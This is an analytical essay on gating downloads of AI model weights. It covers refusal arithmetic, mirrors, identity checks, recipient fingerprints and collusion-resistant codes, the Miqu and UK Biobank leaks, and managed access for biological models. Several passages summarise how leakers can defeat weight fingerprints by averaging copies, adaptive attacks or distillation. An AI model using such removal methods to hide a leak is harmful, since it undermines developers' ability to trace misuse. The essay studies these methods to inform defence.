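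Most people who request a model probably have no harmful plans, so even a fairly accurate gate can refuse many more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them intend misuse. The gate refuses half of those 100, along with 5% of everyone else. Suppose also that 90% of the people it refuses then use a mirror. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic:

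| | Intend misuse | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 |
| Refused at the gate | 50 | 4,995 |
| Still without the weights after others use a mirror | 5 | About 500 |

The gate initially stops 50 of the 100 people who intend misuse and wrongly refuses 4,995 others, or about 100 for each one it stops. Because some of those it stops can get the weights from mirrors, it ultimately keeps them from only 5 of the 100. The gate would have to reject no more than about one in 2,000 honest applicants for its wrong refusals not to outnumber its initial correct ones.

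Honest people can also use mirrors, which is why the last row shows about 500 of them without the weights instead of 4,995. But they may be warier of unofficial copies. If only half of them used a mirror, about 2,500 would still lack the weights, or 500 for each person the gate stopped.

Whether the gate is worthwhile also depends on how much harm misuse and wrongful refusals would cause. If a refused student loses one afternoon and a single misuser could cause many deaths, a developer could reasonably accept 500 wrongful refusals to prevent one misuse. The same ratio would be much harder to defend for a model that labels objects in photographs. The developer would also need some reason to think its questions identify dangerous applicants. A developer that asks for a job title but not a purpose might refuse people who intend misuse no more often than other applicants.

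### When another model will do

An estimate that accounts for mirrors still overstates a gate's effect if people can switch to a different model. In the example, if three of the five people without the weights find an ungated model good enough for their purposes, the gate has prevented two cases of misuse. It may have prevented none if the other two can wait a few months for a better ungated model.

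Good substitutes are easy to find for many language tasks. DeepSeek and Qwen models together accounted for about 14% of Hugging Face downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Chinese models as a whole had 17.1%, slightly more than the American share of 15.8%. These figures suggest that a person refused by Meta has well-known alternatives, though downloads don't measure ability.

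Chinese military users also have language models. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a company that sells them for planning missions and compiling intelligence. The models range from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters and can work with DeepSeek. One of the army's regional commands reportedly uses the system to organise ammunition transport.

Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, warned that domestic models trained to follow Communist Party ideology could make the Chinese army's intelligence analysis less objective. That would give its analysts a reason to keep using some foreign models, though they could choose ungated ones.

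How easily a refused user can switch to another model depends on the task. SAM 3 can find every object that matches a short phrase across images and video, and fewer models can do this than can hold a conversation. Refused SAM 3 users may therefore care more about finding a mirror of the weights than refused Llama users do.

### Whether a short delay helps

Supporters of gates can reply that they don't have to stop everyone. Some misuse is impulsive. A person who wants to make an abusive image in a moment of anger may lose interest if they have to wait a day for the model. Even a login and a form could make some people think about what they are doing, and giving a real name might make them worry about getting caught.

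This argument is reasonable, and the 5 people stopped in the example could be the ones it describes. But no published study seems to have measured the effect for model weights, and the delay works only if the gated page is the quickest way to get them. Automatic approval adds a minute or two, which a one-line download from a mirror avoids. Manual approval can take days, but that gives impatient people a reason to search for an ungated copy, as honest applicants already do.

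A developer could test part of this by comparing how many people abandon a request under automatic approval and under a one-day wait. The comparison would show how many users the developer loses by making them wait, but it would mostly describe honest users, since people planning misuse are unlikely to identify themselves.

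## Can identity checks and download records trace a leak?

Identity checks can give a developer a reliable list of suspects. But if everyone on the list downloaded the same files, a leaked copy doesn't show which of them posted it. To trace a leak, the developer has to mark each recipient's copy by making its weights slightly different. In experiments since 2025, researchers have created marks for thousands of recipients with little loss of model quality, but no developer seems to have publicly identified a leaker this way.

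### Four levels of identity evidence

Developers can ask applicants for several kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Email address the applicant supplies | Someone can read that mailbox, if the developer sends a confirmation message | Anyone can open a free account under any name |
| Institutional email address | An institution gave someone the mailbox | The person may have left, or someone else may have the password |
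| Checked identity document | A named person applied, if the check also matches the applicant to the document | The document may be forged or borrowed, and it doesn't show the person's employer or purpose |
| Agreement signed by an institution | An organisation accepted duties and can say who will use the model | The signatory may lack authority, or the institution may not supervise its staff |

Most gates rely on the first two levels. Hugging Face approves individuals, not organisations, so a developer that wanted an institution to sign an agreement would have to arrange that elsewhere and then approve the accounts the institution named.

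The ranking depends partly on what the developer wants. A passport is better evidence of who a particular person is. A signed agreement binds an organisation that has money and probably wants to keep getting models. The organisation can also promise things a lone researcher could hardly deliver, such as keeping the weights on one monitored server. The best evidence comes from having an institution sign the agreement and name its users, and also checking each user's documents.

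### Why a list of recipients can't name the leaker

Even if Meta had checked the passports of all 4,000 researchers who received LLaMA, it could not have identified the leaker by comparing the torrent's weights with its own. The comparison would have confirmed that the weights matched, but not whose copy had leaked, because all 4,000 copies were identical.

Records can still shorten the list. The developer can rule out anyone it approved after the leak. If it logs completed downloads, which Hugging Face's access report does not include, it can also rule out people who never fetched the files. If 1,000 people remain and there is no other evidence, the average chance that any one of them is the source is at most one in 1,000. It is probably lower, because the source could be someone not on the list, such as an approved user's colleague, a thief or a member of the developer's staff.

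Small accidents sometimes help trace a leak. If the developer replaced a file during the release, the leaked version shows whether the leaker downloaded it before or after the change. LLaMA's leaker left a personal download link among the files, which could have identified the account behind it. A more careful leaker would have deleted the link and posted only the weights.

### How a recipient fingerprint works

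A recipient fingerprint is a small hidden difference in each recipient's copy of the weights. The developer keeps a private table of who received which fingerprint.

In the simplest version, the developer chooses 14 places in the model. At each place it either leaves the weights alone, which stands for 0, or changes them very slightly, which stands for 1. Fourteen bits give 2^14 = 16,384 patterns, enough for each of 10,000 recipients to get a different one, whereas 13 bits give only 8,192. If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from it, reads the pattern and looks up which recipient was given it.

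A mark that identifies a leaked copy has to survive changes to the weights. If one bit of the mark depended on whether a single weight was 0.4213 or 0.4214, quantisation would round both to the same number and erase it. Developers therefore have to spread each bit over many weights or build it into the model's behaviour, for example by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. Secret questions are most useful when someone runs a stolen model as an online service and keeps the files private. After a public leak, the developer can download the copy and inspect its weights directly.

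The same idea works for other kinds of leak. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore sent about two million prompts to AI services, each with a unique fake password, key or link. Each secret went to only one provider, so if someone tried to use it, Moore knew where it had leaked. The providers had no reason to compare their prompts, but people who plan to leak a model might well compare their copies.

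### What recipients can learn by comparing copies

Two recipients can subtract one copy from the other and see every place where their marks differ. If the developer assigned 14-bit marks at random, the two marks differ in about seven places. By choosing 0 or 1 at each of the seven, the pair can produce 2^7 = 128 marks, including their own two. If 10,000 of the 16,384 possible marks are in use, about 77 of the other 126 belong to innocent recipients, so the pair could easily implicate one of them by accident or on purpose.

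People with two marked copies of a model don't need to find the marks, because they can average the two sets of weights. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes the same problem with audio recordings, where averaging several people's marked copies can produce a mark that belongs to someone outside the group. It also considers attackers who know the marks and choose the mixture to incriminate a particular person.

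But the two recipients can't see the places where their marks agree. A longer code can use those places to trace them.

### Codes that resist collusion

*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) introduced the best-known code of this kind. For each position in the mark, the developer secretly picks a probability, usually near 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 at that position with that probability.

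The uneven probabilities make colluders more likely to share a bit. Three colluders all have the same bit 73% of the time at a position where the probability is 0.9 (0.9³ + 0.1³), compared with 25% of the time where it is 0.5. When their bits all match, they see no difference and leave the bit unchanged.

After a leak, the developer scores each recipient by how well their mark matches the leaked one, giving more weight to matches on unusual bits. An innocent recipient's matches and mismatches roughly cancel out, while at least one colluder's score grows with the length of the code. The developer accuses anyone whose score passes a set threshold.

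The length of Tardos's code, in bits, is:

100 × *c*² × ⌈ln(1/*e*)⌉

Here *c* is the largest number of colluders the code should withstand, *e* is the acceptable probability of accusing a given innocent recipient, and the brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and a probability of one in a million, the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits, since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, which rounds up to 14. That is 900 times as many bits as the simple 14-bit mark.

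*e* applies to each innocent person separately, so if it is one in a million and there are 10,000 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent person could be as high as about 1%. To reduce that chance to one in a million for the whole group, the developer would need to set *e* at one in 10 billion, which makes the code 21,600 bits long.

The number of colluders affects the length much more than the number of recipients. Withstanding ten colluders at the original *e* takes 140,000 bits. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, cut the length to about a quarter, which would reduce the 12,600 bits to roughly 3,150. But Tardos proved that, for reasonable error rates, no code can be shorter than his original by more than a constant factor, so the length must still grow with *c*².

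A model with 8 billion weights can easily hold 12,600 bits, but preserving all of them is harder. The code's guarantee assumes that colluders don't change bits they can't see, whereas fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, even if nobody knows where the marks are.

### Experiments on model weights

Researchers have tried several ways of hiding marks in language models. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues trained models to give unusual but sensible answers to secret prompts (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). Guo, Zhu and colleagues at Lenovo hid a separate key for each user in the part of the model that turns words into numbers, and added noise elsewhere in that part to disguise the key's position (*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2025).

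A developer with thousands of recipients needs a fast way to mark each copy, because training a new mark for every recipient would be expensive. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, built a generator that turns a written description, such as a secret phrase and a user's ID, into a small change to the weights. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, marked models that send each piece of text to a few of their many specialised parts, called experts. They trained 64 small add-ons once, then merged a different set of 16 into each copy. Secret phrases make a marked copy use particular experts, which reveal the recipient.

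Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, used a signature that identifies a model's owner instead of its recipient. They chose 192 ordinary questions with two acceptable answers each, so that a model's answers encode a 64-bit signature, with enough spare bits to correct some errors. Sixty-four bits could easily hold a recipient's number, but these experiments don't show how well the method would work if each recipient had a different signature.

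The table gives the main results. A dash means that the main experiments give no figure.

| Work | Marks tested | Effect on quality | After fine-tuning | After quantisation | After merging with another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasery, Hayase and colleagues | Up to 24,576 prompt-and-answer pairs in one model | Little loss | Over 60% of 8,192 pairs survived | – | – |
| Guo and colleagues | One key per user; error rates calculated for 100,000 users | Average score on ten tests about the same | 98.8% to 99.96% detection, by calculation | 100% detection, except 84% for one small model at 4 bits | – |
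| Chen and colleagues | 300 descriptions on each of 15 models | From 2.5 points worse to 6.4 points better on average | Survived in most models | At least 94% success at 8 bits | – |
| Liu, Shin and Wang | 10,000 recipients, all identified correctly | Kept 96.9% of accuracy on average | At least 98% of each mark readable | All marks recovered from the weights at 3 bits | – |
| Hong and colleagues | One owner's signature in each of three models | Accuracy fell by at most 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

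These percentages measure different things. Chen and colleagues counted a mark as successful if the model's answers moved significantly closer to the expected text, at the usual 5% significance threshold. That threshold is reasonable for testing whether the generator works, but far too loose for accusing anyone. If a developer used it to compare a leaked copy with 10,000 recipients' marks, about 500 might match by chance. Liu, Shin and Wang's result is more relevant to leaks because it measures how often they picked the right recipient.

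Losses on individual tests can also be larger than the average. One of Liu, Shin and Wang's models dropped from 55.8% to 49.9% on a programming test, and another from 45.7% to 38.3% on reading comprehension. Some recipients would care about such losses, especially if they wanted to publish research comparing the model with others.

#### Merging and deliberate removal

Merging, which combines the weights of two related models, was the hardest ordinary change for older marks to survive. Two of the earlier methods that Hong and colleagues tested for comparison scored zero in every merging test. *KinGuard* (2026) similarly reports that merging quickly erased two older marks, while its own stayed near 100%. But these are all owner's marks, and the main experiments on the four recipient-marking methods in the table don't cover merging. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues address it separately and propose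 ways to counter it, but there is less evidence on how well a developer could trace a leaker who merged the model before posting it.

A leaker may also know how the marks work. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful. The attacker in that study is a dishonest company that hosts a model and controls what the owner can see. A public leak is easier for the developer in this respect because the developer has the files. However, a leaker with enough computing power can train a new model to imitate the marked one. This erased the mark from the weights in *ZK-Trace* (2026), a study of shared models for detecting interference with satellite navigation.

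#### Tests of collusion

Tests by Liu, Shin and Wang show that a mark needs many more bits to trace recipients who combine their copies than to tell individual recipients apart. Their shortest code, equivalent to 16 bits, has 65,536 patterns, more than enough for 10,000 recipients, but it could not reliably trace even two people who averaged their copies. Their standard code, equivalent to 32 bits, traced every member of groups of up to five. The most resistant code they tested, equivalent to 48 bits, did the same for groups of 20. In one of Guo and colleagues' settings, the developer could still detect eight colluders.

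These codes are much shorter than Tardos's because averaging leaves evidence that the developer can measure. If two of five colluders have a certain symbol, the averaged weights contain it at 40% strength. Tardos's guarantee is stronger because it also covers colluders who choose each visible bit however they like.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues gave each secret prompt to a random subset of 2,048 copies. With about 500 prompts per copy, they almost always caught at least one of three colluders. However, their theoretical guarantee requires about 25 times as many prompts for four colluders as for three. They expect groups to stay small because each new member adds another copy to run, which raises the cost. That makes sense for a company that compares the copies' answers to every query, but colluders who average their weights get a single model that costs no more to run than the original.

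Even an imperfect mark may deter some people. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several organisations train together, points out that colluders cannot reliably estimate their chance of getting caught.

### What happened with Miqu

The 2024 leak of Miqu is the best-known case involving a marked language model, but it provides little evidence that marks can trace leakers.

According to Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*, a user called "Miqu Dev" put the Miqu-1-70b files on Hugging Face around 28 January. A post on 4chan also drew attention to them. The Decoder reported that in most early tests the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company often released models with little explanation.

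Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. Mistral had trained this older model from Meta's Llama 2 so it could start working with a few customers quickly. In the same statement, quoted by VentureBeat, Mensch said the model had been "distributed quite openly".

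Mensch did not explain what the watermark contained. It may have identified the customer or only shown that the model belonged to Mistral. No published account seems to settle this or name the employee or the customer.

Mistral could also have found the source without a watermark. It had only a few early customers to ask, and the employee may have confessed. If each customer received one marked copy, the mark would have identified the company but not the person. Mensch attributed the leak to an employee, which suggests that Mistral had other information or was guessing.

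The leak seems to have had few consequences. Mensch's statement did not mention legal action, although Mistral presumably had a contract with the customer. In the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*, a user argued against removing the files and wrote that Mistral seemed not to care. Mistral might reasonably have let the matter go to keep good relations with an early customer, especially since the model was old.

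### When a mark leads to the wrong person

At best, a recipient fingerprint shows whose copy leaked. The recipient may have posted it, but a colleague could have copied it from a shared drive, or a hacker could have taken it from the recipient's computer. Someone could also have stolen the recipient's access token and downloaded a copy under the recipient's name.

Shawn Presser downloaded the LLaMA weights through the leaker's personal download link, which still worked after the torrent appeared. If Meta had put a different mark in the files for each link, Presser's copy would have carried the same mark as the leaker's.

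A leak could also come from the developer. If it stores the marked copies it sends out, an intruder or an employee could leak one and make the recipient look guilty. ZK-Trace acknowledges that its scheme can't determine whether a copy leaked from the server or from the recipient. A developer could reduce this risk by creating each copy on request and deleting it after delivery, but it could still recreate the mark. A fair investigation would therefore need evidence from outside the developer, such as the recipient's server logs.

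Strong checks on the approved organisation don't remove the problem. Anthropic knew which 40 or so companies it had given access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the reported unauthorised access went through a supplier's systems. According to Fortune, the group responsible had been using the model since its release and still had access when the story came out.

### Verified downloads and their costs

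To trace leaks as well as screen researchers, a verified-access program like the ones proposed in *Beyond the Binary* would need to:

1. check each applicant's documents and get an agreement from their institution;
2. make a copy with its own mark, using a code that resists collusion;
3. deliver it through a link that works once and only for that person;
4. record the completed download and keep the table of marks secure.

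Hugging Face could handle part of this, because it lets developers screen applicants on another site and approve them by script. But a gated repository gives every approved user the same files. Storing a differently marked copy of a 16-gigabyte model for each of 10,000 users would take 160 terabytes, so the developer would probably create copies on request, or send everyone the same main files and mark only a small part for each user.

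Marking each copy differently also inconveniences users, who can no longer compare a download with a single public checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has changed. Two laboratories that get different results would have to consider whether the marks in their copies caused the difference. Under Liu, Shin and Wang's method, the unmarked weights must stay secret, so the developer couldn't let another company distribute them.

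Identity checks also put downloaders' privacy at risk. A database of passports is far more attractive to thieves than a list of email addresses, and it could reveal who is studying a sensitive subject. The developer can limit the damage by deleting each scan after the check and keeping only the name, the mark and the date, but it would have to keep those records for as long as a leak might matter, which could be years. In the EU, an open model could also lose its exemption under the AI Act if the developer used the data for anything beyond the model's security.

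Stricter checks would exclude more people. Independent researchers often have no institution to sign for them, and students would need to persuade someone with the authority to sign. Some academics who applied for OPT-175B waited for months, even though Meta's review required neither passports nor signed agreements.

Stolen accounts and hacked recipients are harder to deal with. One-time links and a notification after each download would help, since a recipient could quickly report a download they didn't make. The agreement could also require institutions to secure the weights and report break-ins. But if the developer blames the recipient for every leak, an institution that discovers a break-in has a good reason not to report it.

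This much effort makes sense only if recipients are forbidden to pass the weights on. Llama's licence lets an approved user put a copy on a public mirror. Every copy downloaded from there carries the same mark, so if one of the downloaders misuses the model, the mark leads back to the approved user who uploaded it.

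## Does gating hold better for scientific and medical models?

Nobody seems to have reported a leak of AlphaFold 3's weights in the two years since Google began sharing them. But other groups soon released models of similar accuracy that anyone can download. Some medical models may be harder to reproduce because their developers trained them on private data.

### How researchers get AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its drug-development sister company, Isomorphic Labs, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024 without releasing its code or weights. After researchers objected, the developers said they were working on a release for academic use within six months, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. They published the code and opened applications for the weights on 11 November, as reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

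Biosecurity was probably not the main reason for the gate. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, said the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added biosecurity risk. The terms do more to protect a commercial interest, since they exclude commercial use and forbid training a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

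They also rule out the lawful mirrors that make Llama's gate easy to avoid. People may use the weights only if they got them directly from Google, and may share them only within their own organisation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* are less strict. They let users distribute the model, which is used to study DNA, under certain conditions.

The AlphaFold 3 form asks applicants whether they will give colleagues access, for example on a shared computing cluster. Boston University tells its researchers to answer no, so each needs their own copy. The university says replies to applications take from a few hours to a few days. The University of York has a separate form for people who use its cluster, and automatically gives them access within 24 hours. Under an arrangement like York's, Google might be able to use its identifier to trace a leak only as far as the university.

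Google doesn't appear to have published how many people have the weights, so the lack of a known leak is hard to interpret. Researchers who want only a few predictions also have less need for a leaked copy. They can use Google's free AlphaFold Server for non-commercial work, although it supports fewer kinds of small molecules and chemical modifications.

### How other groups matched AlphaFold 3

Outside developers could train their own versions because the *Nature* paper explained the method and much of the training data was public. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) points out that a skilled user with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can produce an equivalent model.

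The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, two months before researchers could apply for AlphaFold 3's weights. The company reported a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. In November, within about a week of the release of AlphaFold 3's weights, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 under a licence that allowed commercial use, and reported similar accuracy. By January 2025, ByteDance had published Protenix, another reproduction with broadly comparable reported results. These are the developers' own tests, so a difference of one percentage point means little.

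Drug companies probably gained the most from these models, because Google doesn't give them access to AlphaFold 3's weights at all. The gate may have kept those weights private, but companies soon got the capability anyway.

AI agents could make this kind of reproduction easier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, warns that agents might replicate restricted biological tools or bypass their safeguards. But agents can't easily replace missing data, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* concludes that data limits progress in biological AI more than computing power does. A developer that trains on private data therefore has a better chance of keeping others from reproducing a capability.

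### Gated medical models

A research group at Harvard developed UNI, a model for analysing microscope images of tissue. To keep comparisons between such models fair, the group did not train UNI on the large public slide collections that researchers use for those comparisons. As a result, outsiders can't repeat the training exactly.

Applicants for UNI 2, the successor to UNI, must give their full name, affiliation and an explanation of their intended research, according to *Model Card for UNI*. Their institutional email address must match the main address on their Hugging Face account, and the developers reject Gmail, Hotmail and QQ addresses. Users promise not to distribute the model, even to colleagues, who must apply separately. CONCH, the same group's model for linking tissue images with text, has a similar gate.

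Requiring an applicant's email address to match the one on their Hugging Face account is a stronger check than asking them to type one in, because Hugging Face users have to confirm their account's address. The same rule applies to H-Optimus-1, another tissue-image model, according to Bioptimus' *Hugging Face* page. Academics can download the model, while companies have to use a separate commercial route.

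Stanford University's Shah Lab requires applicants for *motor-t-base*, a model for health records, to have a certificate from CITI, a widely used research ethics course. They must supply a link that the lab can use to verify the certificate. Another of the lab's gated pages specifies the course "Data or Specimens Only Research". Users also accept a health data licence and promise not to conduct experiments that harm people.

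The certificate is better evidence than a ticked box because another organisation issued it. The gate is otherwise fairly open to outsiders. According to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI Longitudinal EHR Datasets*, researchers worldwide can use the lab's related health-record datasets for free for non-commercial work.

Medical developers have a reason to treat weights somewhat like patient records. In June 2026 the Oversight Committee of UK Biobank (2026), which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, warned that people might be able to prompt a model trained on such data to reproduce it. PhysioNet, a site for sharing medical research data, already offers "credentialed access" for models as well as datasets. It hosts *Medical AI Research Foundations*, a collection of models for chest X-rays and tissue images.

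#### Mistakes on the form

Detailed forms give honest applicants more chances to make mistakes. UNI's developers may refuse someone for abbreviating a name or affiliation, or for describing their research too briefly.

The Shah Lab complained on Hugging Face's forum that it couldn't properly explain such refusals to applicants. The website had no box for a reason, and applicants couldn't see a reason sent through the API. Rejected applicants also had no obvious way to correct and resubmit the form, though developers can now reset a request.

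A small research group may be easier to persuade than a large company. In *Academic access for DeepSpot M?*, SrikrishnanRameshbabu, a research fellow at Dana-Farber and Harvard, described being refused access to a biomedical model, probably for giving too little detail. The developers granted access after the applicant explained publicly that the model would support work on a prostate cancer trial. This is only one case, and an applicant from a less famous institution might have found it harder to get a reply.

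### Proposals for managed access

Managed access means giving people more or less access to a model depending on its risks and on who they are. Carter and Butchello's proposal, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, covers tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. It sorts them into four risk levels:

| Risk level | Example | Who could download the full model | Who could use it through an API |
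|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Learned from varied sequences across many forms of life, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
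| High | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new experiments to validate it | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

API users face lighter checks because the host can watch for unusual requests and keep safeguards in place. At the low level, the developer or hosting platform would check an email address or phone number and an affiliation. At the medium level, it might also hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. For the riskiest models, it would check the project itself, for example by reading grant documents or contacting someone else at the institution.

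Licences for models at the two higher levels should prohibit any further sharing. Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature instead of a click, or letting people work with the weights on a protected system that prevents downloads.

AlphaFold 3 seems closest to their example of a very low-risk model, although its broad range of uses might put it in a higher risk category. If it is very low-risk, anyone could download it under their framework. Google's gate is stricter, which again suggests that its purpose is mainly commercial.

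*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) also proposes checking users, with a three-tier system based on banks' anti-money-laundering practices. It argues that filters on a model's inputs and outputs work poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. This is a good argument for checking who uses a model, but a developer that allows downloads still can't see what an approved user designs.

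The main practical problem with these proposals is staffing. Universities build most of the publicly documented biological models, and a small laboratory may have nobody to review applications after the student who built the model leaves. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms, which a research funder could run for groups it already knows. They also warn that checks tend to favour well-funded institutions over newer ones, especially in poorer countries. For this reason, one of their interviewees wanted a person to review applications.

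Some organisations have started putting these ideas into practice. Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of how AI-designed sequences could evade DNA-order screening. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to data and AI tools on its pandemic preparedness platform. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, wrote in early 2026 that NTI would next define the risk levels more clearly and help build a demonstration platform.

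Safeguards are still rare among biology-related models. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 such models, most released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for 3.2%. Over half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, and without them, the figure was 1.4%, or roughly 17 models.

Even that percentage overstates how many biological models have gates, because Epoch AI also counted other safeguards, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data. It checked every reported safeguard by hand, but it may have missed some because AI tools did most of the initial reading. Most of the models probably pose little risk, so a low percentage isn't necessarily alarming. Only about 23% had openly released weights, but many of the others may have been unpublished rather than gated. Epoch AI shares its data on safeguards only with people who have a legitimate reason to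 see it.

### What happened at UK Biobank

UK Biobank shows what can happen even with much stricter checks than most model developers use. It runs background checks on researchers, checks their names against sanctions lists and reviews each project. The researchers' institutions sign a three-year agreement that prohibits sharing, submit annual reports and must delete any downloaded data when the project ends.

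On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer its data, including one that described records of all 500,000 participants. The records did not include names or addresses. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data through them.

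The researchers in charge said that in two of the cases, someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. UK Biobank had stopped most downloads in 2024 and moved researchers to an online platform, but people could still export their results, and nothing checked whether those files contained participants' records.

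Tracing worked better than it did for LLaMA. UK Biobank matched the data with its internal records and linked each listing to an approved project, in two cases from screenshots alone. It could do this partly because the participant codes in a dataset could be traced to the project that had received it.

But the evidence in the second case conflicted. A screenshot in the listing contained codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, while a dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project in Shanghai. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner before explaining the discrepancy, though it said it might reconsider.

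UK Biobank also banned the institutions in the other two cases and suspended the platform for everyone. The suspension interrupted analyses and threatened thesis deadlines for researchers who had done nothing wrong. In June, UK Biobank said it would not reopen the platform until it had a way to check exported files. It estimated that checking them entirely by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

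#### Accidents and old downloads

Researchers had also published data by accident. Scientific journals often require researchers to post their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' data along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices by April 2026, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*.

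UK Biobank responded by threatening permanent bans and legal proceedings in its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*. Since 30 April 2026, it has also required researchers to scan new code files before posting them on GitHub. The scan is probably more useful than the penalties against accidents, since penalties won't deter a researcher who doesn't notice the data in a folder.

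Data from earlier downloads are harder to control. About 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting their copies. Some may have deleted the files without saying so. UK Biobank has the right to audit them, which few model developers have, but it would still struggle to prove that no copy remained on an old laptop or backup drive.

UK Biobank also had some successes. It never allowed downloads of its whole-genome data, its most detailed genetic information, and the listings involved other kinds of records. It also knew of no case in 14 years of anyone identifying a participant without that person's help.

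### Are scientific models less likely to leak?

One explanation for the lack of known leaks is that fewer people receive scientific models. The leak calculation for LLaMA implies that a model with 100 recipients should be much safer than one with 4,000. UK Biobank's experience fits this explanation, since more than 22,000 researchers had used its data. But the developers of AlphaFold 3 and UNI don't appear to have published comparable figures, so we can't tell whether having few recipients explains their lack of known leaks.

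Institutional penalties may also help, because a university has good reason to supervise its staff if one person's mistake could end every project that uses a resource. But the threat of a ban didn't prevent the exports from UK Biobank, perhaps because a temporary employee has less to lose than the institution. The threat may be weaker still for UNI, because individuals accept its terms and their employers may not sign anything.

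Low public demand probably helps prevent leaks of models more than leaks of health records. Few people outside a hospital or laboratory could use a tissue-image model, and structural biologists have good substitutes for AlphaFold 3. Researchers can't replace UK Biobank's records as easily. Even a specialised market can attract sellers. UK Biobank found more than 160 Xianyu listings that mentioned it or seemed related to its data, though most offered analysis services or public statistics.

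A leak of a specialised model might also go unnoticed. UK Biobank paid a company to search the internet for its data and still learned of the first listing from a stranger. A small laboratory is unlikely to have such monitoring. A listing called *UNI fixed*, on a site unconnected with UNI's developers, reproduces the model's description and its instructions for requesting access. That doesn't establish that anyone leaked the weights. To find out, UNI's developers would have to find such listings and compare any files with their own.
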